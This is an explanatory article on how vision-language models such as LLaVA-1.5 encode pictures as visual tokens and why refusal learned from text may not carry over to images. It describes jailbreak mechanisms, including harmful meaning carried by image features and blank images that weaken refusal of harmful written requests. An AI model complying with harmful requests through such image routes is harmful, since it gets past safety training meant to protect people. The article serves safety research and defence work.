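# Visual Token Embeddings and Semantic Leakage in Vision-Language Models

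## How a picture becomes input to a language model

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. Chatbots that describe a photograph or explain a road sign are familiar examples. Many of these models combine an already trained language model, called the backbone, with added components that turn a picture into visual tokens. These are vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length as the vectors the backbone uses for words. Visual tokens can bring a picture's content into the backbone when the typed request doesn't mention it, which is what "semantic leakage" means here.

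Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests mostly with text examples, but a harmful request can also be partly or wholly in a picture. Researchers disagree about whether refusal learned from text still works on such requests and, where it fails, why. Much of the disagreement depends on exactly what the language model backbone receives.

### Words as vectors

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Vicuna, the backbone in the example below, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Each token has a number that identifies its row in the embedding matrix, a table with one row per vocabulary entry. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, each row is a vector of 4,096 numbers. The lookup doesn't depend on context, so the token for "sign" starts as the same vector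 in every sentence.

Context enters in the layers, of which Vicuna-7B has 32. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, write the update as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^l$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a_i^l$ comes from attention, which mixes in information from other positions in the sequence, and $f_i^l$ comes from a small network that works on each position separately. Attention in a language model is causal: a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones.

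After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by another matrix to get one score per vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats. It builds every answer this way, including refusals.

A language model needs a vocabulary entry only for the embedding lookup at the start. The later layers do the same arithmetic on any vector of 4,096 numbers, so vision-language models can pass them vectors computed from an image.

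### One picture through LLaVA-1.5

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, an open model built from a vision encoder called CLIP, a small projector and the Vicuna backbone. The model is simple and public, and much of the research on visual tokens uses it.

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a stop sign and types "What should I do here?" The software pads or crops the picture to a square and resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels. (*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes padding, Neo and colleagues describe cropping, and Hugging Face's *LLaVa*, the documentation of a widely used version, offers padding to users who want to match the original.) The encoder then divides the square into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. Since 336 / 14 = 24, this gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches, each with 14 × 14 ×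 3 = 588 colour values.

CLIP turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers and passes the vectors through 24 layers. Its attention has no causal mask, so each patch's vector can include information from every other patch, and the vector for a plain red patch can end up reflecting the sign around it. LLaVA-1.5 takes the vectors from the second-to-last layer and leaves out the one that CLIP computes for the whole picture, leaving 576 of the 577.

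These features already have some relation to language, because CLIP's image network was trained together with a text network to give a picture and its matching caption similar vectors. But Vicuna's word vectors were learned separately from CLIP and have a different width, so Vicuna can't use CLIP's output directly.

The projector bridges the two. For one patch vector $x$ it computes

$$f(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

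as Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, write it. $W_1$ takes the 1,024 numbers to 4,096, and $W_2$ takes those 4,096 to another 4,096. Between them stands $\phi$, a function called GELU that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero; without it the two matrices would collapse into one. The same function applies to each patch on its own. Zhan and Derr (2025), in *Inverse-LLaVA*, count 20,979,712 parameters in this projector, about 0.3% of a 7-billion-parameter model.

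| Step | Shape | Numbers held |
|---|---|---|
| Resized picture | 336 × 336 pixels, 3 colours | 338,688 |
| CLIP features | 576 × 1,024 | 589,824 |
| Visual tokens | 576 × 4,096 | 2,359,296 |
| Visual tokens plus a 20-token prompt | 596 × 4,096 | 2,441,216 |

The projector converts CLIP's 1,024 numbers into a form the backbone can process. Its output has four times as many numbers but no more information about the picture, because the projector computes them all from the original 1,024.

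In the last step, the software joins the 576 visual tokens and the prompt's word vectors into one sequence. With a prompt of 20 tokens, the picture takes up about 97% of the positions. The prompt format that Hugging Face documents puts the picture between the marker that opens the user's turn and the user's words. Causal attention lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the picture's hidden states are the same whatever question follows. The model can therefore combine picture and question only at the positions of the question and the answer.

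A word's vector must be one of roughly 32,000 rows in a table, while a visual token can fall anywhere in a 4,096-dimensional space. People can still read some visual tokens as words, but the share depends heavily on the method. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports that 68% are readable with its own technique, compared with 24% and 32% with two older ones.

### What the projector learns, and from what

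*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the two stages of training for the first version of LLaVA. The first stage updates only the projector's weights and leaves the encoder and the backbone frozen. The training data are pictures with captions, 558,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5. Each pair becomes a short conversation in which the user asks for a brief description and the caption is the correct answer.

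Leaving out the fixed request, the loss (the quantity that training makes as small as possible) is

$$\mathcal{L}(W) = -\log P_\Theta\big(X_a \mid f_W(H_v)\big) = -\sum_{t} \log P_\Theta\big(x_t \mid f_W(H_v),\, x_{<t}\big)$$

Here $H_v$ stands for the encoder's features, $f_W$ for the projector with weights $W$, $X_a$ for the caption with tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$, and $P_\Theta$ for the probability that the frozen backbone gives. If the backbone gives the tokens of a three-token caption probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, their product is 0.02 and the loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. Training works backwards through the frozen backbone to compute how a small change in each projector weight would change the loss, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the caption more probable.

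The formula has no term for the distance between a visual token and any word's vector. A projector that sent the patches of a stop sign to the exact vector for "sign" would get no credit for doing so, except in so far as the caption became more likely. Liu and colleagues do speak of aligning image features with the backbone's word embeddings, but the alignment that this loss rewards is alignment in use. Whatever vectors make the backbone produce the caption will do. (When Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, wanted visual tokens to lie close to word vectors, they had to add a separate term for it.)

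The formula has no term for safety either, so a correct caption of a weapon lowers the loss in the same way as a correct caption of a kitten.

Gröger and colleagues give the best evidence so far that this stage constrains the projector only loosely. They found that training on 10 to 20% of the usual 558,000 pairs gave most of the benefit. They also trained two projectors on different datasets and averaged the weights in various proportions, and every mixture scored better overall than either original. Finally, they calculated a projector without training or paired captions, using the means and main directions of spread of the image features and of the word vectors. This projector beat the trained one in three of seven combinations of encoder and backbone, and averaged 98% of the trained one's score in the other four. It did worst on tests that involve reading text in pictures.

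They conclude that the first stage performs a coarse alignment that many different projectors achieve equally well. However, these benchmark scores come after the second stage of training, which may correct many of a rough projector's errors. Good projectors also cannot always be blended. When two started from different random weights, a standard captioning score fell from about 80 for each alone to 0.7 for their average, so the solutions do not all lie in one connected region. This matters for safety because a picture's meaning can reach the backbone through vectors that differ a lot from one projector to the next, and the training loss does not favor any of them.

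The second stage trains the projector and the backbone together on pictures with questions and answers, using 665,000 examples for LLaVA-1.5. The loss has the same form and counts only the answer tokens. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) attributes most of what LLaVA can do to this stage rather than to the architecture. The first stage is still enough for some tasks. Liu and colleagues show a model that had completed only the first stage, with Vicuna's weights unchanged, correctly giving the colour of a man's shirt in response to a prompt that didn't mention the colour.

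Accounts of the training recipe conflict on two details. Yang and colleagues write that the encoder is trained in the second stage as well, whereas *Visual Instruction Tuning* describes it as frozen throughout. Both practices exist, since the settings file of a later LLaVA-type model on Hugging Face lists the encoder as trainable. Neo and colleagues write that LLaVA had no next-token pretraining on image–text pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the caption stage in both LLaVA papers.

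The second stage also complicates before-and-after comparisons because it changes the weights of the backbone language model. If the finished system refuses less than Vicuna did, the cause may be the picture or the changed weights, and only a test of the finished system on text alone can separate the two.

### Other ways to connect a picture

Many models keep LLaVA's general design but change the number of visual tokens. InternVL3.5 takes pictures of 448 × 448 pixels and merges each 2 × 2 block of tokens into one, which leaves 256. LLaVA-NeXT instead encodes up to five views of a picture separately, producing as many as 2,880 visual tokens, according to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026).

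The Q-Former, from the model BLIP-2, is a more elaborate connector. It is a small transformer with a fixed set of learned query vectors that gather information from all the patches by attention. The backbone receives only the results, so a visual token no longer corresponds to one place in the picture. InstructBLIP, a successor to BLIP-2, trains only the Q-Former on visual instructions and leaves the backbone's weights unchanged, so the complication about changed weights does not arise.

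Flamingo, a model from DeepMind, marks the picture's place in the input sequence but puts none of its content there. Instead, gated cross-attention layers added to a frozen backbone let the hidden states of the words draw on image features. Each new layer has a learned gate that starts closed, so at the start of training the backbone behaves exactly as it did on text. The picture's meaning still enters the backbone, but strictly speaking there are no visual tokens.

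All of these are adapted models, made by attaching a vision encoder to an existing language model. A natively multimodal model is one whose developers say they trained it on pictures and text together. It may still have an encoder and a projector, but its backbone was never a finished text-only model that had learned to refuse requests before pictures were added. Results from LLaVA-1.5 may therefore not carry over to such models, although native training does not guarantee that the safety training included pictures.

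### Three things called semantic leakage

Semantic leakage here means that a picture's meaning passes through its projected features into the backbone, where it can affect the answer even though the prompt's words do not state it. Suppose a user photographs a bottle of bleach and asks, "Can I drink this?" The question does not mention bleach, so a good answer depends on information from the picture. The connector is meant to pass this information to the backbone, and without it the model could not use the picture. Leakage becomes a safety problem only when the meaning is harmful and the safeguards respond only to the prompt's words.

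Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, also use the term "semantic leakage", but for a fault in text models. When they gave GPT-4o the opening "He likes yellow. He works as a", it continued with "school bus driver". The word "yellow" had influenced the answer, though it should have had no bearing on the man's job. They wrote 109 prompts, each paired with a control prompt that left out the irrelevant concept, and counted how often the concept was closer in meaning to the first prompt's continuation than to the control's. All 13 models they tested scored well above the 50% expected by chance, with GPT-4o between 70% and 85% depending on the measure of similarity. Unlike the influence in the bleach bottle example, which is proper and does not show in the text, the influence here is undue and its source is visible in the text.

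The third use comes from privacy research. Many systems store documents or pictures as embedding vectors, and someone who obtains the vectors may be able to reconstruct part of the private content. This kind of leak gives information to a person who should not have it, whereas in a vision-language model the information leaks to the model's own backbone.

*Jailbreak in Pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023) gave early evidence that image features can carry harmful content into a model even when the accompanying text contains none.

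### Refusal learned on text

A language model that has only been pretrained on large amounts of text will continue a dangerous request as readily as a harmless one. Developers then train it further by giving it example answers to imitate, including refusals. They also collect people's judgements of which of two answers is better and train the model towards the preferred kind. Testers search for requests that still get harmful answers, a practice called red teaming, and developers can add what they find to the training material. For the models discussed here, nearly all of this material has been text. The training leads the model to refuse requests that it treats as harmful. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal.

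Since the model computes each token of its answer from hidden states, a coming refusal ought to leave a trace there before the first word appears. The usual way to look for it is to average the hidden states at some layer $l$ over requests that the model refuses, average them again over requests that it answers, and subtract:

$$r^{l} = \overline{h}^{\,l}_{\text{refused}} - \overline{h}^{\,l}_{\text{answered}}$$

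The vector $r^l$ is a refusal direction. How far a new request's hidden state lies along it roughly indicates how close the model is to refusing. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed theirs from harmful and harmless instructions. In 13 open chat models, they found that altering hidden states along this direction changed whether the models refused, so it has a causal role, at least for text. We can also use $r^l$ to compare how far a harmful sentence and a picture with the same meaning move the hidden states along it. This comparison needs some care, because a direction computed from sentences may not be the right measure for pictures.

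Most studies judge safety by the answers themselves. They send the model $N$ harmful requests and have a judge, usually another language model, decide whether each answer $y_i$ is harmful:

$$\text{Unsafe rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{\mathcal{J}(y_i) = \text{True}\}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the judge $\mathcal{J}$ labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Yang and colleagues use 750 harmful prompts with matching pictures and Beaver-dam-7B, a judge trained on human ratings. If the judge labeled 150 of the 750 answers harmful, the unsafe rate would be 20%. Rates from papers that use different judges or requests are hard to compare. A low rate can also come from a model that misreads the picture and talks about something else, or from one that refuses every request, so careful researchers also report ordinary ability and over-refusal.

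*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that safety training can fail in language models because of mismatched generalisation, and this may also explain why refusal learned on text fails on pictures. Pretraining is vast and gives a model abilities in many forms of input, while safety training is much smaller and covers fewer of them. The model can therefore understand a harmful request and comply with it when the request comes in a form that safety training didn't cover. LLaVA-1.5 looks like a clear candidate for this failure. Its caption stage taught the projector to make pictures usable by the backbone, its second stage taught the system to answer questions about them, and the LLaVA papers describe no data in either stage meant to teach refusal of harmful pictures.

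Still, mismatched generalisation only indicates where failure is possible. A model may refuse in situations that its safety training never contained, and only experiments can settle how far refusal extends. Those experiments have to distinguish two situations. In the first, the harm is in the words and the picture adds no meaning to it. Yang and colleagues note that a blank or irrelevant picture can be enough to make a model comply with a harmful written request that it would have refused as text alone. In the second, the words are bland and the picture supplies the harm. Refusal can then work only if the harmful meaning reaches the language model, so this is the situation in which semantic leakage matters.

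## What the projected image features encode

In a model like LLaVA-1.5, an image can affect the answer only through its visual tokens, each a list of 4,096 numbers that people can't interpret by inspection. Researchers therefore use methods called lenses, which compare a visual token with vectors of known meaning to find the closest words. The three main lenses give very different estimates of how much of an image is encoded in a form that resembles language, and even a high estimate doesn't show that the model uses that information.

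### Three ways of reading a visual token

Krojer and colleagues treat all three lenses as versions of one lookup. Each lens takes the hidden state $h$ at an image position, which at the input is the visual token itself, and scores it against a set of reference vectors. It then lists the words that belong to the few highest-scoring vectors. The lenses differ in where the reference vectors come from and in how they compute the score.

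The simplest lens takes its reference vectors from the embedding matrix. If $e_j$ is the row for vocabulary entry $j$, the score is the cosine similarity

$$s_j = \cos(h, e_j) = \frac{h \cdot e_j}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert}$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. Krojer and colleagues call this EmbeddingLens. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, use the same method under the name EmbedLens.

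The logit lens instead uses the output matrix, which normally scores possible next tokens. With $u_j$ as the output vector for entry $j$, the score is

$$s_j = h \cdot u_j$$

The highest-scoring words under the logit lens are roughly those the model would predict next if the remaining layers did nothing. The lens therefore tends to work best near the end of the network, where hidden states are already close to a prediction.

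LatentLens, the method that Krojer and colleagues introduced, compares $h$ with the hidden states of words in real sentences. They ran about 3 million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs, through each backbone as plain text. They stored the hidden states at eight layers, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary entry at each layer. If $r_{s,t}^{m}$ is the stored vector for the word at position $t$ of sentence $s$ at layer $m$, then

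$$s_{s,t,m} = \cos\big(h,\, r_{s,t}^{m}\big)$$

The layer $m$ can differ from the layer that $h$ came from. Because hidden states depend on context, LatentLens can separate senses of a word that the other two lenses merge. It returns the sentence along with the word.

A small example with three-dimensional vectors shows how the choice of lens changes the reading. The visual token is $h = (2, 1, 2)$, which has length 3. The first three rows below are vocabulary vectors, and the last two are stored hidden states.

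| Reference vector | Numbers | Inner product with $h$ | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sign" | (1, 2, 2) | 8 | 0.89 |
| "dog" | (2, −2, 1) | 4 | 0.44 |
| "the" | (0, 4, 3) | 10 | 0.67 |
| "stop" in "a red stop sign" | (2, 1, 1) | 7 | 0.95 |
| "stop" in "the bus will stop here" | (−1, 2, 2) | 4 | 0.44 |

For "sign", the inner product is 2·1 + 1·2 + 2·2 = 8, and dividing by the two lengths gives 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89. EmbeddingLens searches the first three rows and returns "sign". If the output matrix held the same three vectors, the logit lens would return "the", whose vector is longer. LatentLens searches the last two rows and returns "stop" from the sentence about the road sign. (Attention is causal, so only the words before "stop" make its two vectors differ.)

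### How many visual tokens the lenses can read

Krojer and colleagues applied the three lenses to 15 vision-language models. They built nine of these by pairing each of three backbones (OLMo-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-7B) with each of three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). They trained only the projector in these nine, using images with long captions, which left the backbone text models unchanged. The other six were finished models released by other developers, including LLaVA-1.5-7B.

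For each of the nine, the researchers sampled 100 picture patches and took the top five words from each lens. GPT-5 then judged the words, given the picture with the patch and its immediate neighbours outlined in red. A token counted as readable if at least one of the five words named something visible in the region, expressed a related idea or named something elsewhere in the picture. To check the judge, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves. GPT-5 agreed with their majority verdict in 84.4% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement.

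With LatentLens, 68% of visual tokens were readable on average across models and layers, compared with 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with the logit lens. Results from the two older lenses also varied much more between models. In the nine controlled models, EmbeddingLens made 34 to 62% of tokens readable with an OLMo backbone but under 20% with Qwen2. With the logit lens, less than a quarter were readable in the early layers of all nine models, but 60 to 80% were readable in the late layers of the OLMo models. The share for LatentLens mostly stayed between 60 and 85% throughout. Studies that relied on only one of the older lenses could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about visual tokens because they chose different backbones or layers.

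Results varied more across the finished models. With LatentLens, 86% of tokens were interpretable in Molmo-7B-D, 78% in Molmo-72B, and between 55 and 62% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. In two larger models, LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, only 33 to 35% were interpretable. Krojer and colleagues do not identify the reason.

Two of the paper's side experiments provide a baseline for these percentages. After 100 of 12,000 training steps, when the projector had learned almost nothing, the judge still called about 12% of tokens readable. A projector trained only to answer "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was scored about 38%, but its readable tokens kept producing the same few general words, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". A score in the thirties can therefore come from words that fit almost any picture, which makes the result for the two larger models hard to interpret.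 The same backbone and encoder reached 72% after caption training, well above that level. In a wider sample, about 65% of the readings that the judge accepted named something visible in the region itself, rather than a related idea or an object elsewhere.

Rendered text (words shown in a picture) gave the most literal matches. In one example from OLMo-7B with CLIP, the best LatentLens matches were exactly the words in the picture, while the logit lens tended to return plausible continuations, such as "potato" where the picture said "couch". This single example doesn't show how often such matches occur. With DINOv2 as the encoder, the tokens for such pictures matched general words such as "screenshot". A harmful sentence in a picture may therefore reach one backbone almost word for word, while another may receive only a sign that some text is present.

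### Meaning that survives a simple mapping

In OLMo-7B with CLIP, the image encoder's features already had a structure that a linear map could align with the backbone's. Krojer and colleagues tested whether the three-layer projector used in the nine controlled models was mainly responsible for turning visual features into something like words. They replaced it with a single matrix, which can only rotate, stretch and combine the encoder's features. Readability fell from 72.3% to 72.1%. On average, 2.1 of each token's top five words matched the original model's, compared with 2.5 when they repeated the original training from a different random start.

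DINOv2's tokens were about as readable as those of the other encoders, even though it learned from pictures alone. With Llama 3, LatentLens could interpret 77% of DINOv2's tokens and 62% of SigLIP's. Readable tokens might be less surprising from CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions together. The encoder didn't need captions, but the projector did, as the failure of the "top" or "bottom" training shows. Developers therefore could not keep harmful concepts out of the backbone merely by choosing an encoder that was never trained on harmful text.

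The DINOv2 results also show that readable tokens don't guarantee good answers. Captions from the models with DINOv2 averaged 4.4 out of 10 on an automatic quality score, compared with 6.8 for the models with CLIP and SigLIP.

Privacy research offers separate evidence that image features keep their meaning under linear maps. In *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied leakage in the privacy sense, from the single vector an encoder produces for a whole image. They linearly mapped vectors from four embedding models, including CLIP and Gemini's, into a space they controlled, where they searched for descriptive tags. A language model then turned the tags into captions.

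Chen and colleagues had difficulty recovering exact tags, scoring below 0.25 out of 1. When they also gave credit for closely related tags, agreement with the tags they retrieved using their own embedding of the same picture rose to about 0.8. By a standard measure of word overlap, captions written from the recovered tags shared nearly half their content with captions written from the true tags. The general subject of a picture therefore survives compression into one vector and a linear map, but details are often lost.

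Chen and colleagues also conclude that leaking a single data point is enough, because the overlap score exceeded 20 out of 100 when they fitted the map to one pair of vectors. But under their formula, a linear map fitted to one pair sends every vector to a multiple of the same vector, so the search would start from the same direction, or its exact opposite, for every picture. The score of 20 therefore looks more like what a generic caption would get by chance than a sign that information about a particular picture leaked. The results with thousands of pairs don't have this problem.

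### Visual tokens resemble text at middle layers

LatentLens compares across layers, so it can also show which stage of text processing a visual token most resembles. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens at the input, where they join the word embeddings, most resemble text from later layers. In OLMo-7B with SigLIP, most of their closest matches came from layer 8. In Qwen2-7B with SigLIP, the closest matches came from layer 16 no matter which layer the visual token was at. All six finished models showed a similar jump to a later layer, although in Qwen2-VL-7B it went only to layer 4.

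This may be because the encoder has already mixed information from the rest of the picture into each patch's vector. The vector for a clock on a stone tower would then resemble the vector for the word "clock" in context more than the word's embedding without context.

Visual tokens also change less than word tokens in the early layers. In the models with frozen backbones, the cosine similarity between a hidden state and its starting vector often fell below 0.4 by layer 4 for words, but often stayed above 0.8 into the middle layers for visual tokens. One likely cause is that visual tokens are often 10 to 100 times as long as word vectors, so each layer's update turns them less. For example, an update of length 1 at right angles to a vector turns it by 45 degrees if the vector has length 1, but by about 0.6 degrees if it has length 100.

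Fan and colleagues tested this by shrinking LLaVA-1.5's visual token vectors to a hundredth of their length. The early layers then changed the tokens much as they change text, but the model understood images less well. They also trained versions of the model in which visual tokens skipped the early layers. Versions in which the tokens entered at layer 4, 5 or 6 averaged 52.9 to 53.3 on a set of image tasks, slightly above the ordinary model's 52.7. Entry at layer 10 lowered the average to 51.3. So the early layers contribute little to visual tokens in this model, which fits the resemblance that LatentLens found.

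Not every model works this way. In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose developers also trained the backbone on pictures, the similarity of visual tokens to their starting vectors dropped from 0.96 to 0.10 across the layers. Still, the finding complicates any comparison of how pictures and sentences move a model towards refusal, because a picture and a sentence with the same meaning may be at different stages of processing at the same layer.

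### Which tokens carry the picture

Fan and colleagues studied how meaning is distributed across the 576 visual tokens LLaVA-1.5 uses for each picture. They grouped the tokens by similarity, using 10,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. Some groups were almost identical across photographs, so they could carry little information about any particular one.

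Some of these repeated tokens are what researchers call sinks, tokens that carry little content but have an unusual role in the computation, typically by drawing a large share of attention. Others, about 30% of all visual tokens, draw little attention and most closely resemble punctuation or word fragments. Fan and colleagues call these "dead" and the remaining roughly 60% "alive", because the latter differ from picture to picture and lie closer to word vectors.

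To test the classification, they removed each kind of token before it reached the backbone and measured performance on 12 benchmarks in four groups.

| Tokens removed from LLaVA-1.5-7B | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Avoiding invented content | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| All sinks | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| All dead tokens | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
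| Equally many live tokens, at random | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |

Removing the sinks made no real difference, and removing the dead tokens helped the model locate objects. Removing the same number of live tokens hurt every group of tasks, but the loss on general questions was only 1.5 points, so much of the live content must be repeated in several tokens. Deleting a few live tokens at random would therefore be an unreliable way to remove a harmful object from what the backbone receives.

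A single live token can also encode an object together with its colour and number, or a short written word. Fan and colleagues made 70 test pictures in which an object or some characters fitted exactly into one patch. In the 30 pictures of objects, the model correctly recognised six objects, and for five of those it also gave the right colour and number. It could read "Jack" from one patch, but usually failed on strings such as "gb" that the tokenizer splits into pieces. So few successes provide little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary photographs.

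The split into live and repeated tokens may be limited to older models. LLaVA-1.5-13B showed nearly the same pattern as the 7B version, and Fan and colleagues trace the repeated tokens to CLIP. They found no such repetition in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL, whose visual tokens were more varied. The 60% figure therefore describes LLaVA-1.5 and its encoder, and there is no reason to expect 40% of a newer model's visual tokens to be disposable.

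### Why the two studies disagree about input embeddings

Fan and colleagues conclude that visual tokens already match the backbone's input embeddings well enough to reveal the objects in a picture. Krojer and colleagues used the same cosine lookup but found that input embeddings made few visual tokens readable in some models. The findings conflict mostly because the two studies counted different things.

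Fan and colleagues base their conclusion on a test in which a labelled object counts as found if its name appears among the top five words of any visual token in the picture. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 tokens per picture, so each label has 2,880 chances to appear. Krojer and colleagues instead drew tokens at random and measured the share that the judge could relate to the picture.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog, and "dog" is among the top words for 12 of the 576 image tokens, while the other 564 yield only word fragments. The first measure counts that label as a complete success because the dog is detectable somewhere in the input. The second measure gives 12 / 576, or about 2%, because most tokens don't resemble the vocabulary embedding of a word for anything in the scene.

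A second count by Fan and colleagues supports this explanation. Among tokens inside the outlined area of a labelled object, about 2% returned the object's name at the input, rising to around 10% after layer 7. This is far below even the weakest EmbeddingLens results of Krojer and colleagues in some layers, but Fan and colleagues also used a stricter standard. A token on a dog's ear that returned "furry" would fail their test for the label "dog", while the GPT-5 judge would probably accept it.

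The 60% figure for live tokens is a third kind of measure, because Fan and colleagues defined live tokens by how they cluster and checked them by removing them. A token can be live in this sense even if no lens decodes it into a sensible word. For safety, the first measure is often the most relevant, because the backbone can respond to a harmful object that is recoverable from even a few tokens.

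### From readable to used

A lens shows that someone outside the model can recover a meaning from a vector, but not whether the model uses that meaning when it answers. Krojer and colleagues state that they did not study how their readings relate to the model's behaviour. Testing whether the model uses the meaning requires changing the visual tokens and observing the effect on the output.

The removal tests do this, but coarsely. They show that LLaVA-1.5 uses its live tokens as a group and can do without the others, but not which meaning in which token mattered. A small case from the same paper shows that guesses based on readings can be wrong. Fan and colleagues gave the model a picture of the digit 9 and asked for its colour. EmbedLens found nothing related to green in the digit's token at any layer, yet the model correctly answered "green". It still answered "green" when they recoloured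 the digit blue, but its answer changed when they changed the colour around the digit. The model had been using the surroundings, so reading only the digit's token would have missed the source of the answer.

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, intervened more precisely and argue that visual tokens can resemble text too much. They took vectors for the words of training captions and computed their principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. The leading directions were nearly the same for captions from different datasets, which suggests that they reflect general features of language rather than particular subjects. Saini and colleagues then removed the part of each visual token that lay along the first $k$ of these directions:

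$$v_{\text{new}} = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big((v - m)\cdot k_i\big)\,k_i$$

Here $m$ is the average of the text vectors and $k_i$ is the $i$-th direction, with length 1. For example, in two dimensions, with $m = 0$ and a single text direction $k_1 = (1, 0)$, the token $(5, 2)$ would become $(0, 2)$, losing the large component it shares with language and keeping the smaller one.

The models described pictures more accurately after the part was removed, which suggests that it didn't carry the pictures' content. Without retraining, the share of descriptions mentioning an object that wasn't there fell from 52.8% to 45.6% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 35.2% to 29.8% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. General benchmark scores rose slightly. A simple classifier could also identify objects more easily from the altered hidden states than from the originals, at every depth of the network.

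LLaVA-1.5 may have improved partly by mentioning fewer objects overall, since it also mentioned fewer of the objects that were present (75.1% instead of 77.9%). Qwen2.5-VL showed no such drop. The experiments give good evidence that these directions affect the models' output and that removing them improves it. They give weaker support to the explanation that Saini and colleagues prefer, in which training makes visual tokens resemble language and obscures visual detail. The caption loss rewards likely captions, not resemblance to text. The same improvement could occur if visual tokens shared a large component that happened to lie along those directions.

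This result is compatible with the high readability that LatentLens found. A visual token can resemble text in general, because it has a component that nearly all words share, or it can resemble a particular word in a particular context. Only the second kind of resemblance carries information about the picture. Saini and colleagues show a few patches that were first decoded with the logit lens as "a", "in" or a punctuation mark and then, after the removal, as "bench", "refrigerator" or "deck". Visual tokens may be too close to language in one respect and still differ from it in others, so a single measure of distance between pictures and text could miss the differences that matter.

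None of these experiments deals with harmful content in particular. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldCLIP*, do so by changing the encoder. They retrained CLIP so that a harmful picture receives nearly the same vector as a harmless picture of a similar scene. For a harmful generated picture $\bar v$ and its harmless counterpart $v$, the main part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\cos\big(\mathcal{V}(\bar v),\, \mathcal{V}_0(v)\big)$$

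where $\mathcal{V}$ is the encoder in training and $\mathcal{V}_0$ is a frozen copy of the original. Other terms keep the vectors of harmless pictures and captions where they were, so that systems built around CLIP continue to work.

The training data consist of 195,000 sets, each with a real picture and caption and a generated picture and caption meant to be harmful. Poppi and colleagues labelled the generated pictures and captions separately. In 30.5% of the generated pairs only the caption was harmful, and in 8.4% only the picture was. In one example they give, the caption is about fraud but the picture shows an ordinary office. Some harmful meanings that words can express have no visible form, so a picture alone cannot pass them to a backbone.

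Poppi and colleagues report that LLaVA produced fewer harmful outputs with their retrained encoder than with earlier encoders adapted for safety. Their most detailed results are for text-to-image generation. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of harmful images on one set of prompts fell from 38.1% to 3.5%. That test replaced CLIP's text encoder, so it supports the general method but not any claim about visual tokens. The LLaVA result is relevant to visual tokens because LLaVA receives images only through its encoder. Almost any change to the encoder would therefore alter LLaVA's answers, but Poppi and colleagues also provide evidence that harmful meaning can be changed there while most harmless meaning stays in place.

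The loss trains the encoder to represent a harmful picture as a harmless one, so the backbone receives less harmful content to repeat or recognise. Fewer harmful captions therefore do not mean that the backbone has learned to refuse. The same training would make a model worse at warning about a weapon in a photograph, because the model has to detect the weapon first.

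## The view that images shift the model away from where it learned to refuse

Vicuna and similar backbones learned to refuse from text, so refusal training acted only on hidden states that came from words. On one view, refusal fails because an image moves the hidden states away from those, even if it shows nothing harmful. A user may type a harmful request in plain words that the backbone can easily process, but with 576 visual tokens earlier in the sequence, the hidden state at the last position differs from those that refusal training covered. The model may then answer a request that it would have refused without the image.

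If this view is right, semantic leakage isn't the cause of these failures, because they don't depend on what the picture means. A picture with no meaningful content should also weaken refusal about as much as an ordinary one, which researchers can test.

### The blank picture

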